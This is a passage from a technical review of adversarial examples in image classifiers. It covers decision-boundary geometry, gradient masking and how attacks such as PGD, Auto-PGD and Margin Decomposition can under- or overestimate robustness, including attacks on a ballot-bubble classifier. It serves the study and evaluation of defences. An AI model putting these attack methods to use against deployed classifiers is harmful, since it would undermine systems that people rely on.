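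Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks, training a separate one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test pictures. For each vulnerable picture, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball several times as large as the smallest successful attack. When the ball was twice as large, at least one of the 2,000 changes fooled the network for 0.17% of the pictures. That share rose to 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, it was only 2.5% even at ten times.

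These numbers are small, as the theory predicts, but many are far too large for a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws from a CIFAR-10 ball at ten times the attack's length would find an error for about 3 pictures in 100,000, but they found one for 41 in 100. The digit network of Szegedy and colleagues shows a similar excess. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made it misclassify 5% of pictures, while a flat boundary at the average distance would give about 3 errors in 100 million. One possible reason is that some pictures lie much closer to the boundary than the average or the attack suggests. For CIFAR-10, a true distance of 60% of the attack's length would be enough to explain the result at ten times that length. The other possible reason is that a boundary that looks flat near the picture may curve farther away, or there may be other boundaries at that distance. The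 experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The same formula changes how we should read a well-known experiment in favour of large regions. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to adversarial pictures to see how easily the wrong label disappeared. They used 125 adversarial pictures for each of three classifiers, with 100 random probes per picture at each noise level. Removing every wrong label took noise considerably stronger than the change that had created the adversarial picture. They concluded that adversarial pictures are not isolated, although the regions around the originals were much more stable.

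The ImageNet network took 146,523 numbers as input. With that many inputs, if a misclassified picture lies past a flat boundary by only 1% of the noise's length, 99.99% of random probes will stay on the wrong side. So the experiment rules out tiny specks, but a picture can keep its wrong label under a lot of noise while sitting only just inside the region. When the noise was as strong as the original change, nearly all the ImageNet pictures either kept the wrong label in every probe or lost it in every probe. A flat boundary can't explain a picture that loses the wrong label every time, because at most half of all directions lead back across the boundary. Some of these regions must therefore be narrower than the half-space in the formula.

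### Connected, but not always within reach

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether each class occupies one region or many. They took two inputs that an ImageNet network assigned to the same class and tried to join them by a path that stayed within that class. If the straight line between them left the class, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point in the class and repeated the procedure on each half.

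They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. Some pairs were two ordinary photographs. Others joined a photograph to an adversarial picture of something else, or to random noise altered to get the same label. They found a path every time. An adversarial "puma", for instance, belongs to the same region as the real pumas. On this evidence a misclassified region near a picture is part of the wrong class's main territory. The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two photographs from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. (The check on each path relied on sampled points, so a very thin gap could have escaped it.)

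An attacker can't use all of these paths, because many of them leave the allowed set. In the toy classifier, for example, the points in the disc of radius 0.8 that are assigned to class 2 and class 3 form two separate slivers, one for each class and one on each side. The slivers meet only above the tip of the wedge, which is outside the disc, one unit from the original input. A search that stays inside the disc can't get from one sliver to the other without passing through correctly classified points.

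### Counting the directions that lead across

If the boundary of a misclassified region is flat, the maximum number of mutually orthogonal directions that lead into it from a picture can be calculated exactly. Let r be the distance from the picture to the boundary. A step of length ε reaches the boundary if the cosine of its angle to the shortest route is at least r/ε. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal steps add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² such steps can reach it. When r is a tenth of ε, 100 orthogonal steps can all reach the boundary, although a random step has a chance of only 1.5 in 100 million. A misclassified region can therefore be reached in many independent directions and still fill almost none of the volume around the picture.

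Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to measure real networks, but with the loss in place of the boundary. They treated the loss as linear and looked for orthogonal steps that each raise it by at least γ. The largest possible number of these steps is (ε‖g‖/γ)², rounded down, where g is the gradient of the loss. (Their printed formula has the ratio upside down.) They call γ a proxy for the distance to the boundary. Since they didn't know what rise in loss would change the prediction, they tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the most misclassified pictures.

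The toy classifier shows why testing several directions was necessary. At (0, −1), the loss initially rises fastest straight up, but a step of 0.8 in that direction doesn't cause a misclassification. Accepting 71% of that initial rate allows two orthogonal directions, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and both lead to wrong predictions.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 orthogonal directions in which L2 changes of up to 5 made a fully connected digit network misclassify an input. About 25 of them also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2. Random changes drawn from the space spanned by the directions fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time. If the draws were uniform, a single flat boundary would allow at most half of them to succeed, because a direction and its opposite can't both cross it. So either the draws favoured the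 original directions or there were boundaries on several sides.

The counts may be too low because the method only tries steps that lean towards the loss gradient, so it never tries a route to the boundary that begins without a rise in loss. They may also be too high because Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered pictures back to valid pixel values, which changes the directions. When the researchers whose study is described next repeated this on 100 digit pictures, no pair of clipped directions was still exactly orthogonal.

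### Fifty directions from each picture

The most detailed measurements so far come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They tested four networks (two designs, each with ordinary and with adversarial training) on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that causes misclassification, then for the shortest one orthogonal to all those already found, until they had 50. They kept pixel values valid during the search, so they didn't need to clip them afterwards.

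Their search minimises 1/(cross-entropy loss) plus a penalty on the length of the change, which pushes the loss up while keeping the change short. They found that they also had to require a positive margin loss at the end, meaning that some wrong class must score higher than the true one. Without this condition, they explain, the search could end at a uniform output, where all classes score the same.

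Robey and colleagues illustrated the same ranking with their two outputs. With ten classes, 1/loss is 0.43 for a uniform output, but about 1.44 when one wrong class has just overtaken the true class and the others have almost no probability. Of two changes of equal length, the search would select the one that produces the ten-way tie over the one that produces the misclassification.

The table gives the share of pictures that have a boundary within a given L2 distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It compares the first direction found with the tenth, using the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

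| Training | L2 distance | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 89% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97% | 81% |

Adversarial training pushes the boundary several times further from the input. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the distance to the boundary grows more slowly than the number of directions, and mostly over the first few, so it isn't dramatically longer in the tenth direction than in the first. For the ordinary network, the changes to the input were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

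A single flat boundary does not easily explain misclassifications found in several orthogonal directions. If the first direction is the shortest route to a flat boundary, every direction orthogonal to it runs parallel to that boundary and cannot reach it. A flat boundary is somewhat more plausible if the first direction is not exactly the shortest route. But suppose the search found ten orthogonal directions, with a distance of 0.1 along the first and 0.25 along each of the other nine. A single flat boundary could produce all ten distances only if the true shortest distance were at most 0.064, so the search would have overshot it by more than half. It seems more likely that the boundary curves around the picture, or that boundaries with several classes lie close by.

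For each picture, Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random mixtures of their 50 directions and searched along each one for the boundary. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly, but for occasional mixtures it was much greater. They conclude that their results refute both the idea of isolated pockets and the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary. I would put more weight on the first conclusion if a selection effect didn't affect both. They report distances only for mixtures where the boundary lay within valid pixel values. In the larger subspaces, these could be as few as 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the robust one, and the boundary may well be further away in the rest.

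The search was harder on digit pictures, finding fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of them. Most of the misclassified points lay in thin layers between the decision boundary and the limit of valid pixel values, because nearly all digit pixels are already black or white.

### Which way the boundary curves

A decision boundary can bulge towards a correctly classified picture or curve around it like the wall of a bubble. Paiton and colleagues call the bulge positive curvature and the bubble shape negative curvature. In thousands of dimensions, the same boundary can bulge towards the picture in some directions and curve around it in others.

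Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. It curved noticeably in a few, where the curvature skewed negative, and different images shared many of these curved directions. The networks were much more sensitive to noise along the shared directions than to noise at right angles to them.

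Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. For ordinary networks near natural pictures, the average was again negative. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in earlier work, having tested them on spheres, whose curvature is known. The formula that Fawzi and colleagues print is wrong unless the gradient has length 1. A version that rescales the gradient is more accurate than the test suggests. Its reported errors are exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would cause, and one zero among 3,072 values hardly matters. The two groups still agree that curvature is negative on average.

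A third set of measurements fits less well with a boundary that bends round the original picture like a bubble. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary in 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 pictures. Random steps from just outside a bubble should mostly stay outside, but from adversarial pictures only just over the boundary, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. The difference in scale may explain the conflict, because curvature describes the boundary at a single point, while the shortest step they checked was more than twice the average size of the attack's change.

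### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class each of the 50 directions led to, and measured the variety with entropy, which is higher when more classes appear in more equal shares. For the smaller network design, adversarial training raised the entropy for all classes except birds and ships, eight of the ten, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. For the larger design, it raised the entropy for only six classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. So adversarial training usually makes the neighbouring classes more varied, but the effect is modest and depends on the network.

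This is consistent with Seguin and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks spread their mistakes over slightly more classes. It doesn't show that several wrong classes compete at the same point, the condition that lets cross-entropy loss rise without an error, because one direction can lead to "deer" and another to "frog" without the two classes ever having similar logits.

### How much of the neighbourhood is misclassified?

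Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if even one allowed input is misclassified. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how likely the prediction is to stay correct under a random change. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines it as the probability that the margin loss stays negative when the change is drawn from a chosen distribution. The table shows some of the paper's results for one network design on CIFAR-10.

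| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| On FGSM examples | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| On PGD examples | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

A classifier can have fewer misclassified points around its images than another and still have one within an attack's reach more often. The network trained on FGSM examples fails against PGD almost every time, yet withstands nearly 89% of random changes at the smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues' method does better than PGD training on random changes but scores 13 points lower against PGD.

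He and colleagues saw something similar with distances. After adversarial training, boundaries in random directions were further from CIFAR-10 pictures but closer to digits, even though the training is meant to push the nearest boundary away. (They clipped their pictures too, so their directions were not exactly orthogonal either.)

Zhang and colleagues note that no simple formula converts the margin loss into the cross-entropy loss when there are many classes. Their guarantee therefore depends on an unknown constant, the lowest loss at any misclassified input. That constant is at least ln 2, or about 0.693, so the share of random changes that cause misclassification can't exceed the average loss over those changes divided by 0.693.

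### How many regions surround a picture?

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates the number of regions around an image where a classifier confidently predicts some class at around 10 to the power of some hundreds. The paper shows that one small pattern, added to many images at once, can push each of them into a different class of the attacker's choice. At a resolution of 224 × 224, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

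To estimate the number of regions from this, Fort assumes that N regions surround each picture and that their classes are random and independent across pictures. A pattern moves each picture into one of these regions. With C classes, the probability that all n pictures land in their target classes is (1/C)ⁿ. For at least one pattern to work, N must therefore be about Cⁿ, which is 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand classes and a hundred pictures.

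But simultaneous attacks don't require many regions. Suppose there are just two classes, and each picture has one flat boundary nearby, each facing a different direction. Each picture then has only two regions around it. Choosing a side for each of n pictures puts n linear conditions on the pattern. If the n directions are independent and the pattern's size is not restricted, a pattern with 150,528 free numbers can meet all the conditions. Fort's formula would nevertheless give 2ⁿ regions. His experiments establish that the boundaries near different pictures face in different enough directions for one pattern to meet all the conditions. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the connected regions that Fawzi and colleagues found, unless "region" means any distinguishable patch rather than a separate piece.

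### What a two-dimensional slice can hide

Many papers illustrate these regions with a coloured map of a flat slice through the input space. Unlike a projection, a slice preserves the distances between the points in it. But it shows only two dimensions out of thousands, and researchers have to choose which two.

A random two-dimensional slice through input space makes an image look farther from misclassification than it is. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from the image in 3,072 dimensions, a random plane through the image typically meets it at a distance of about r · √(3,072/2) ≈ 39r. By contrast, a slice along two adversarial directions makes boundaries look close on all sides. Two misclassified regions that look separate in a slice may be connected outside it.

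Starting from a CIFAR-10 picture of a biplane, Fort optimised the two directions of a slice until the regions classified as "laptop" spelled "AGI" and those classified as "turtle" formed a tortoise, against a background classified as "daisy". A slice shows how the points on it are classified, but it is poor evidence of what is typical unless its directions come from a rule fixed in advance and the same pattern appears for many pictures.

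### Where the loss and the boundary part company

Cross-entropy loss varies along the decision boundary. With ten classes, it can range from about 0.69, where the true class ties with one other class and the rest have almost no probability, to 2.30, where all ten classes are equally probable. A correctly classified point near a ten-way tie can therefore have a higher loss than a misclassified point just across the boundary near a two-way tie.

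Thin regions make this worse. If only a thin layer of the allowed set lies beyond the decision boundary, the wrong class's score can't rise far above the correct class's there, so the loss stays low. The slivers in the toy disc are at most 0.093 deep, and the loss inside them stays below the loss at the top of the disc, which is correctly classified.

With two classes, the loss and the margin loss peak at the same point whatever the boundary's shape, so curvature alone can only mislead the search for that point. This happens because the gradient at the original picture extrapolates to a more distant boundary in a straight line.

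These mechanisms plausibly matter in large networks, though this is an inference. Adversarial training may have opposing effects, since flatter boundaries make the gradient a better guide to misclassification, while more varied neighbours split it among more classes. Researchers could test this with boundary points like those Paiton and colleagues collected, by recording the loss at each point and how many classes nearly tie there.

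## Why does an attack stop short of a boundary within its reach?

An attack can fail even when the point with the highest loss in the allowed set is misclassified, as FGSM did in the toy classifier's square. A gradient attack uses only the slope of the loss at the points it visits. Rounding can make the computed slope zero, or following the slope can lead to a local maximum instead of the highest loss in the set. Even a useful slope doesn't determine how far to step.

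### Gradients that round to zero

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 20 doesn't change their order at any input, so the predictions, decision boundaries and true robust accuracy stay the same. The gradient of the margin loss becomes 20 times longer but keeps its direction. The cross-entropy gradient, however, weights each wrong class by its probability, and those probabilities shrink exponentially as the logits move apart.

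Even a tiny gradient has a direction, and under an L-infinity limit PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits, which hold about seven significant digits. Adding less than 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. The smallest positive number the format can hold is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes 0.

In the form that software computes, the cross-entropy gradient has one term for the true class, weighted by 1 − p, and one for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. With two classes, the weights come out like this:

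| Logit gap | Exact weight of both terms | Stored weight, true class | Stored weight, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

When the true class's logit leads by a gap of 20, softmax computes its probability p as 1 divided by 1 + 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic that sum rounds to 1, so p is exactly 1 and the true-class term of the gradient is zero. This happens at any gap above about 16.6. The wrong-class term doesn't reach zero until the gap is about 104.

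Between those two gaps, the attack still moves, but its steps only raise the wrong class's logit and don't account for the true class's. In the toy classifier with its logits multiplied by 20, the correct gradient at (0.2, −1.1) points up and to the right, but the stored gradient points only to the right. At (0, −1), the stored gradient is zero because the two wrong-class terms cancel. Above a gap of 104, the stored gradient is zero everywhere, so PGD ends where it started.

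The partial loss seldom makes an attack fail. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network measured in *ADS-C* had a median gap of 14.4, not far below 16.6, yet PGD routinely reduces the accuracy of such networks to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the full failure on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing all the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, which changes no prediction, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Without the division, a better search did not help. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the network's 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, while a targeted attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits gave 41.16%.

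Large logits make cross-entropy a better objective, but they also make its computed gradient less able to lead an attack to the maximum. For a given cross-entropy loss, the margin loss can vary over a range of ln(K − 1), and multiplying the logits by 20 makes this range 20 times narrower in the original units. In the toy classifier, doubling the logits moves the point of highest loss in the disc of radius 0.8 from (0, −0.2), which is classified correctly, to about (0.48, −0.36) and its mirror image, which are misclassified.

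With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss rank all inputs identically, so two-class problems isolate the effect of the arithmetic. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to tell marked from blank bubbles on scanned ballots, then attacked them using Auto-PGD with each loss. The table shows some of the robust accuracies they measured. The "harder" training data include ambiguous marks.

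| Network and training data | Loss | ε = 8/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true robust accuracy must be zero. If measured accuracy levels off above zero or rises with ε, the attack has failed to find misclassified images within its reach.

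Mahmood and colleagues examined the failure in individual images. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. A similar image with a gap of 36.6 had a non-zero gradient. All 1,000 images they attacked on the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had a zero gradient at the first step. Random starts don't reliably fix this, because the gradient can be zero at the new starting point too.

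Counting the zeros in the gradient therefore tests directly for this failure, and plotting the loss surface can also reveal it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, mapped the cross-entropy and margin losses over the same slices around a picture. The cross-entropy map had large blank areas where the margin map still showed a slope, so the network's logits held the information the attack needed.

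### When one half of the margin loss takes over

Switching to the margin loss avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its gradient can also be misleading. The loss has one term for the highest wrong-class logit and one for the true-class logit, and these may push the input in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) describes cases where one term dominates and steers the attack in a poor direction.

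Their illustration has a single input number x, which starts at 0 and can move between −2 and 2. The true class is class 1. At x = 0, a step to the right lowers both logits, but the true-class logit falls faster. If it falls by 3 per unit, say, and the wrong-class logit by 1, the margin loss rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right and ends at x = 2, where the prediction is still correct. The misclassified inputs are on the left, near −2, and an attack that only raised the wrong-class logit would have reached them.

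In this example, the attack stops short of the boundary because it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to a lower local maximum. The gradient is accurate, and the objective's global maximum is in the right place.

To measure the imbalance in a real network, Ma and colleagues look at the input numbers for which the two terms' gradients have opposite signs. They split these into two groups according to which term's gradient is larger in magnitude, add up the size of the net gradient in each group, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Suppose the wrong-class term has gradient (2, −1, 1) and the true-class term has gradient (−1, 3, 1). The third number is excluded because its two gradients have the same sign. The wrong-class gradient is larger for the first number, leaving a net size of 1, and the true-class gradient is larger for the second, leaving a net size of 2, so the ratio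 is 2.

A high ratio is a warning sign but not a measure of how wrong an evaluation is. One tested defence had a higher ratio than two others, yet was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust than them.

Their Margin Decomposition attack has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it climbs only one term, alternating between the terms from one restart to the next. For the other 80 it climbs the full margin loss. In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. They ran it on 17 CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255. On six, it measured a robust accuracy more than 2 points below the best of four other single attacks, and they count these six as affected. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since one defence qualified at 2.04 points and another missed at 1.96. For four of the six, the gap to ordinary PGD was enormous:

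| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference here, so the objective was not the main problem. The table doesn't prove that imbalance was to blame, because Margin Decomposition also takes much larger steps at the start, which Ma and colleagues found clearly helped. In a separate, cleaner test, they ran 20-step PGD with the same step size on each loss. Maximising the wrong-class logit alone worked better than maximising the full margin loss on these four defences, but not on a network with standard adversarial training. For one image, lowering the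 true-class logit left the margin loss flat, while moving the opposite way raised that logit and sharply increased the margin loss.

Three of the six affected defences use label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class a probability below 1 and to split the rest evenly among the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the wrong-class logits and leaves the true-class term dominant. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell from 44.70% to 44.54% under Margin Decomposition. The gain of almost 6 points under PGD therefore did not reflect a real increase in robustness.

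This failure is hard to notice because the usual signs of gradient masking are absent. On the four defences in the table, PGD beat the one-step FGSM, and with an unlimited ε it succeeded every time. Where PGD had failed, 100,000 random samples per picture found no misclassified inputs either. On the adversarial interpolation network, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered measured accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

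Even SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients, did worse than PGD. It estimates the slope by evaluating the loss at random nearby points, but it still climbs the same surface. It fooled the adversarial interpolation network on 24.8% of pictures, and on 40.3% once Ma and colleagues gave it the two-stage objective. The practical test is therefore to maximize each term separately and see whether either works better than the two together.

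### Steps of the wrong size

Plain PGD with signed steps moves almost every input number by the same amount each time. If the best value for one number is 0.07 and the step is 0.2, the attack can alternate between 0 and 0.2 for as long as it runs. With a much smaller step, the attack gets closer to a peak in the loss, but it moves slowly and tends to settle on the first peak it reaches. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which gave no better final result. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

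Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set, and reviews its progress at checkpoints. With a budget of 100 steps, these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size was not halved last time, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

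Each time the attack halves its step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which reduces the zigzagging. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. It beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. The average gain was modest. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under the most reliable fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD.

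In the restart rule, the "best" point is the one with the highest loss, whatever the prediction. If the loss peaks at a correctly classified point, as in the toy disc, Auto-PGD just reaches that point more reliably. It also performs poorly on very uneven loss surfaces. On most of the networks where fixed steps beat it, the extreme step of 2ε worked best, and Croce and Hein compare PGD with such a large step to an informed random search.

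### Surfaces full of peaks

Some training methods produce such surfaces. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of pictures, and reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two variants that take less computation and need no attacked pictures. Clean logit pairing pairs unaltered pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

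Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the cross-entropy loss of such networks over random slices around a picture and found distorted surfaces, which can have many local peaks. They then searched for better PGD settings. These are their results for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3:

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same, 10,000 starts |
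|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Better attack settings and more starting points removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the two low-compute methods, but reduced that of adversarial training by only 7 points. Rounding probably doesn't explain the apparent robustness of logit squeezing, since that method keeps the logits small. Adversarial logit pairing, which does use attacked images, kept 88.9% accuracy under attack on digits without further adversarial training.

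Mosbach and colleagues also ran the attack 10,000 times on individual pictures and recorded the final loss of each run. They marked a loss of 2.30, or ln 10, above which a ten-class prediction must be wrong. For some pictures, the attack exceeded that loss only from a favourable starting point. If one start in 1,000 leads to a misclassified input, a single run fails to find one 99.9% of the time, 100 runs all fail about 90% of the time, and 10,000 runs all fail about 1 time in 20,000.

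An evaluator can recognise this kind of surface because the measured accuracy keeps falling as the step size, number of steps or number of starts increases. A gradient-free attack may also beat PGD. Against logit squeezing, SPSA with one start reduced accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% for PGD at its default settings.

Uneven surfaces can also appear by chance. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, teaches a network to give similar outputs for a picture and an attacked copy of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 networks with the same settings but different random seeds. Under 10-step PGD, one network had 24.41% accuracy and another had 28.72%. Under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, the first had 24.26% and the second had 12.15%, so the network with the higher PGD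 accuracy was the weaker one.

With those settings, 7 of 10 training runs went wrong in this way. Doubling the weight on similar outputs reduced that to none of 10, and some faulty runs recovered by themselves as training continued. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set if the slope at the attack's last point stayed constant. This figure should be near zero when an attack has finished raising the loss, and it rose sharply in the faulty runs. But it is also zero when the gradient has vanished, so a low value can't rule out rounding.

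### What remains in current classifiers

These failures still occur, though now mostly in unusual designs. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examines classifiers that fit a small network to each input and then classify that network's weights. The gradient shrinks as it passes back through the fitting loop, so these classifiers looked robust under PGD. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the attack used an approximate gradient that avoided this problem.

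*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) checks for gradient masking by comparing PGD with SPSA, and finds it in only one type of model. SPSA was the weaker attack on the others, which the paper takes as confirmation that their gradients are sound, but the comparison doesn't establish this. SPSA estimated each slope from only 16 or 32 samples, against 8,192 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so it might have been weaker than PGD even if the gradients were masked. It also can't reveal imbalanced gradients, because it tries to increase the same loss as PGD.

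In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues rescale the logits before every attack step to make the cross-entropy gradient as large as possible relative to a fixed rounding error. With two classes, this sets the gap between the logits to about 1.28. They tested the attack on 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from 2018 to 2021, at ε = 8/255. On the defence whose logits Croce and Hein had divided, rescaling lowered the measured robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%. On the other 14, it lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points.

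Yu and colleagues attribute these improvements to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the 39-point drop but doubtful for the rest. Adversarially trained networks rarely have gaps above 5, and at a gap of 5 the 32-bit format still stores the weight 1 − p to about one part in 100,000.

Rescaling also changes the objective. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 0.1 and another by 1. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the closer rival about 2.5 times the weight of the other. If rescaling widens the smaller gap to 1.28, the larger gap grows to 12.8, the ratio of the weights rises to about 100,000 to 1, and the gradient points almost entirely towards the nearest rival. Running the unscaled attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove most of the rounding error without changing the rivals' weights.

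## Which attack objectives follow the predicted class?

An attacker can replace cross-entropy with a function whose sign gives the prediction, such as the margin loss. Some other functions with this property make poor attack objectives because they don't provide a gradient the attack can follow.

### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for a targeted attack. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target class, with no fixed ε. It minimises

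size of the change + c · f(altered picture)

where c is a positive constant. They wanted f to be zero or negative if and only if the classifier predicts the target class.

The table shows their results for 1,000 attacks on a digit classifier with random target classes. pₜ and zₜ are the target class's probability and logit, and pₒ and zₒ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. Softplus(a) is ln(1 + e^a), a smooth version of max(a, 0). The average L2 change includes only successful attacks.

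| Objective | Formula as printed | Zero or negative when | Average change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − cross-entropy loss for the target | pₜ is at most 0.37 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | max(pₒ − pₜ, 0) | the target leads or ties | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(pₒ − pₜ) − ln 2 | the target leads or ties | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) | pₜ is at least 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −ln(2pₜ − 2) | never (undefined) | 3.58 | 100% |
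| f6 | max(zₒ − zₜ, 0) | the target leads or ties | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(zₒ − zₜ) − ln 2 | the target leads or ties | 3.53 | 100% |

Ties aside, only f2, f3, f6 and f7 meet the "if and only if" condition. The objective f4 requires a target probability of at least one half, which is sufficient for success but not necessary. If the output is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the target is class 2, the attack has already succeeded, but f4 is still 0.1.

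The formulas for f1 and f5 can't be right as printed. Minimising f1 would push the target's probability down, so its sign looks wrong. The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The most likely correction to f5 is −ln(2pₜ), which is zero when the target's probability pₜ is one half.

Meeting the condition did not make an objective effective. Objectives f2 and f3 meet it but failed more than half the time. Objective f5 doesn't meet it, even when corrected, but worked nearly as well as f6. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the hardest target class for each picture, f2 succeeded 18% of the time and f6 still succeeded every time.

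Of the four objectives that always succeeded, cross-entropy (Carlini and Wagner's f1) needed the largest changes, about 25% larger than f6. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but f2, f3 and f4 often failed to find an adversarial example, which is surely worse. With both formulas corrected, f1 and f5 differ only by a constant, which can't move the minimum for a given c. Their results differ, so at least one corrected formula probably isn't what Carlini and Wagner ran. I wouldn't use this table to rank the target's cross-entropy against the margin.

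### Why probabilities made a poor guide

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the size of the gradient. Their attack moves away from the original picture only if c times the slope of f exceeds the penalty for moving. On the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that starts nearly flat and then steepens. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

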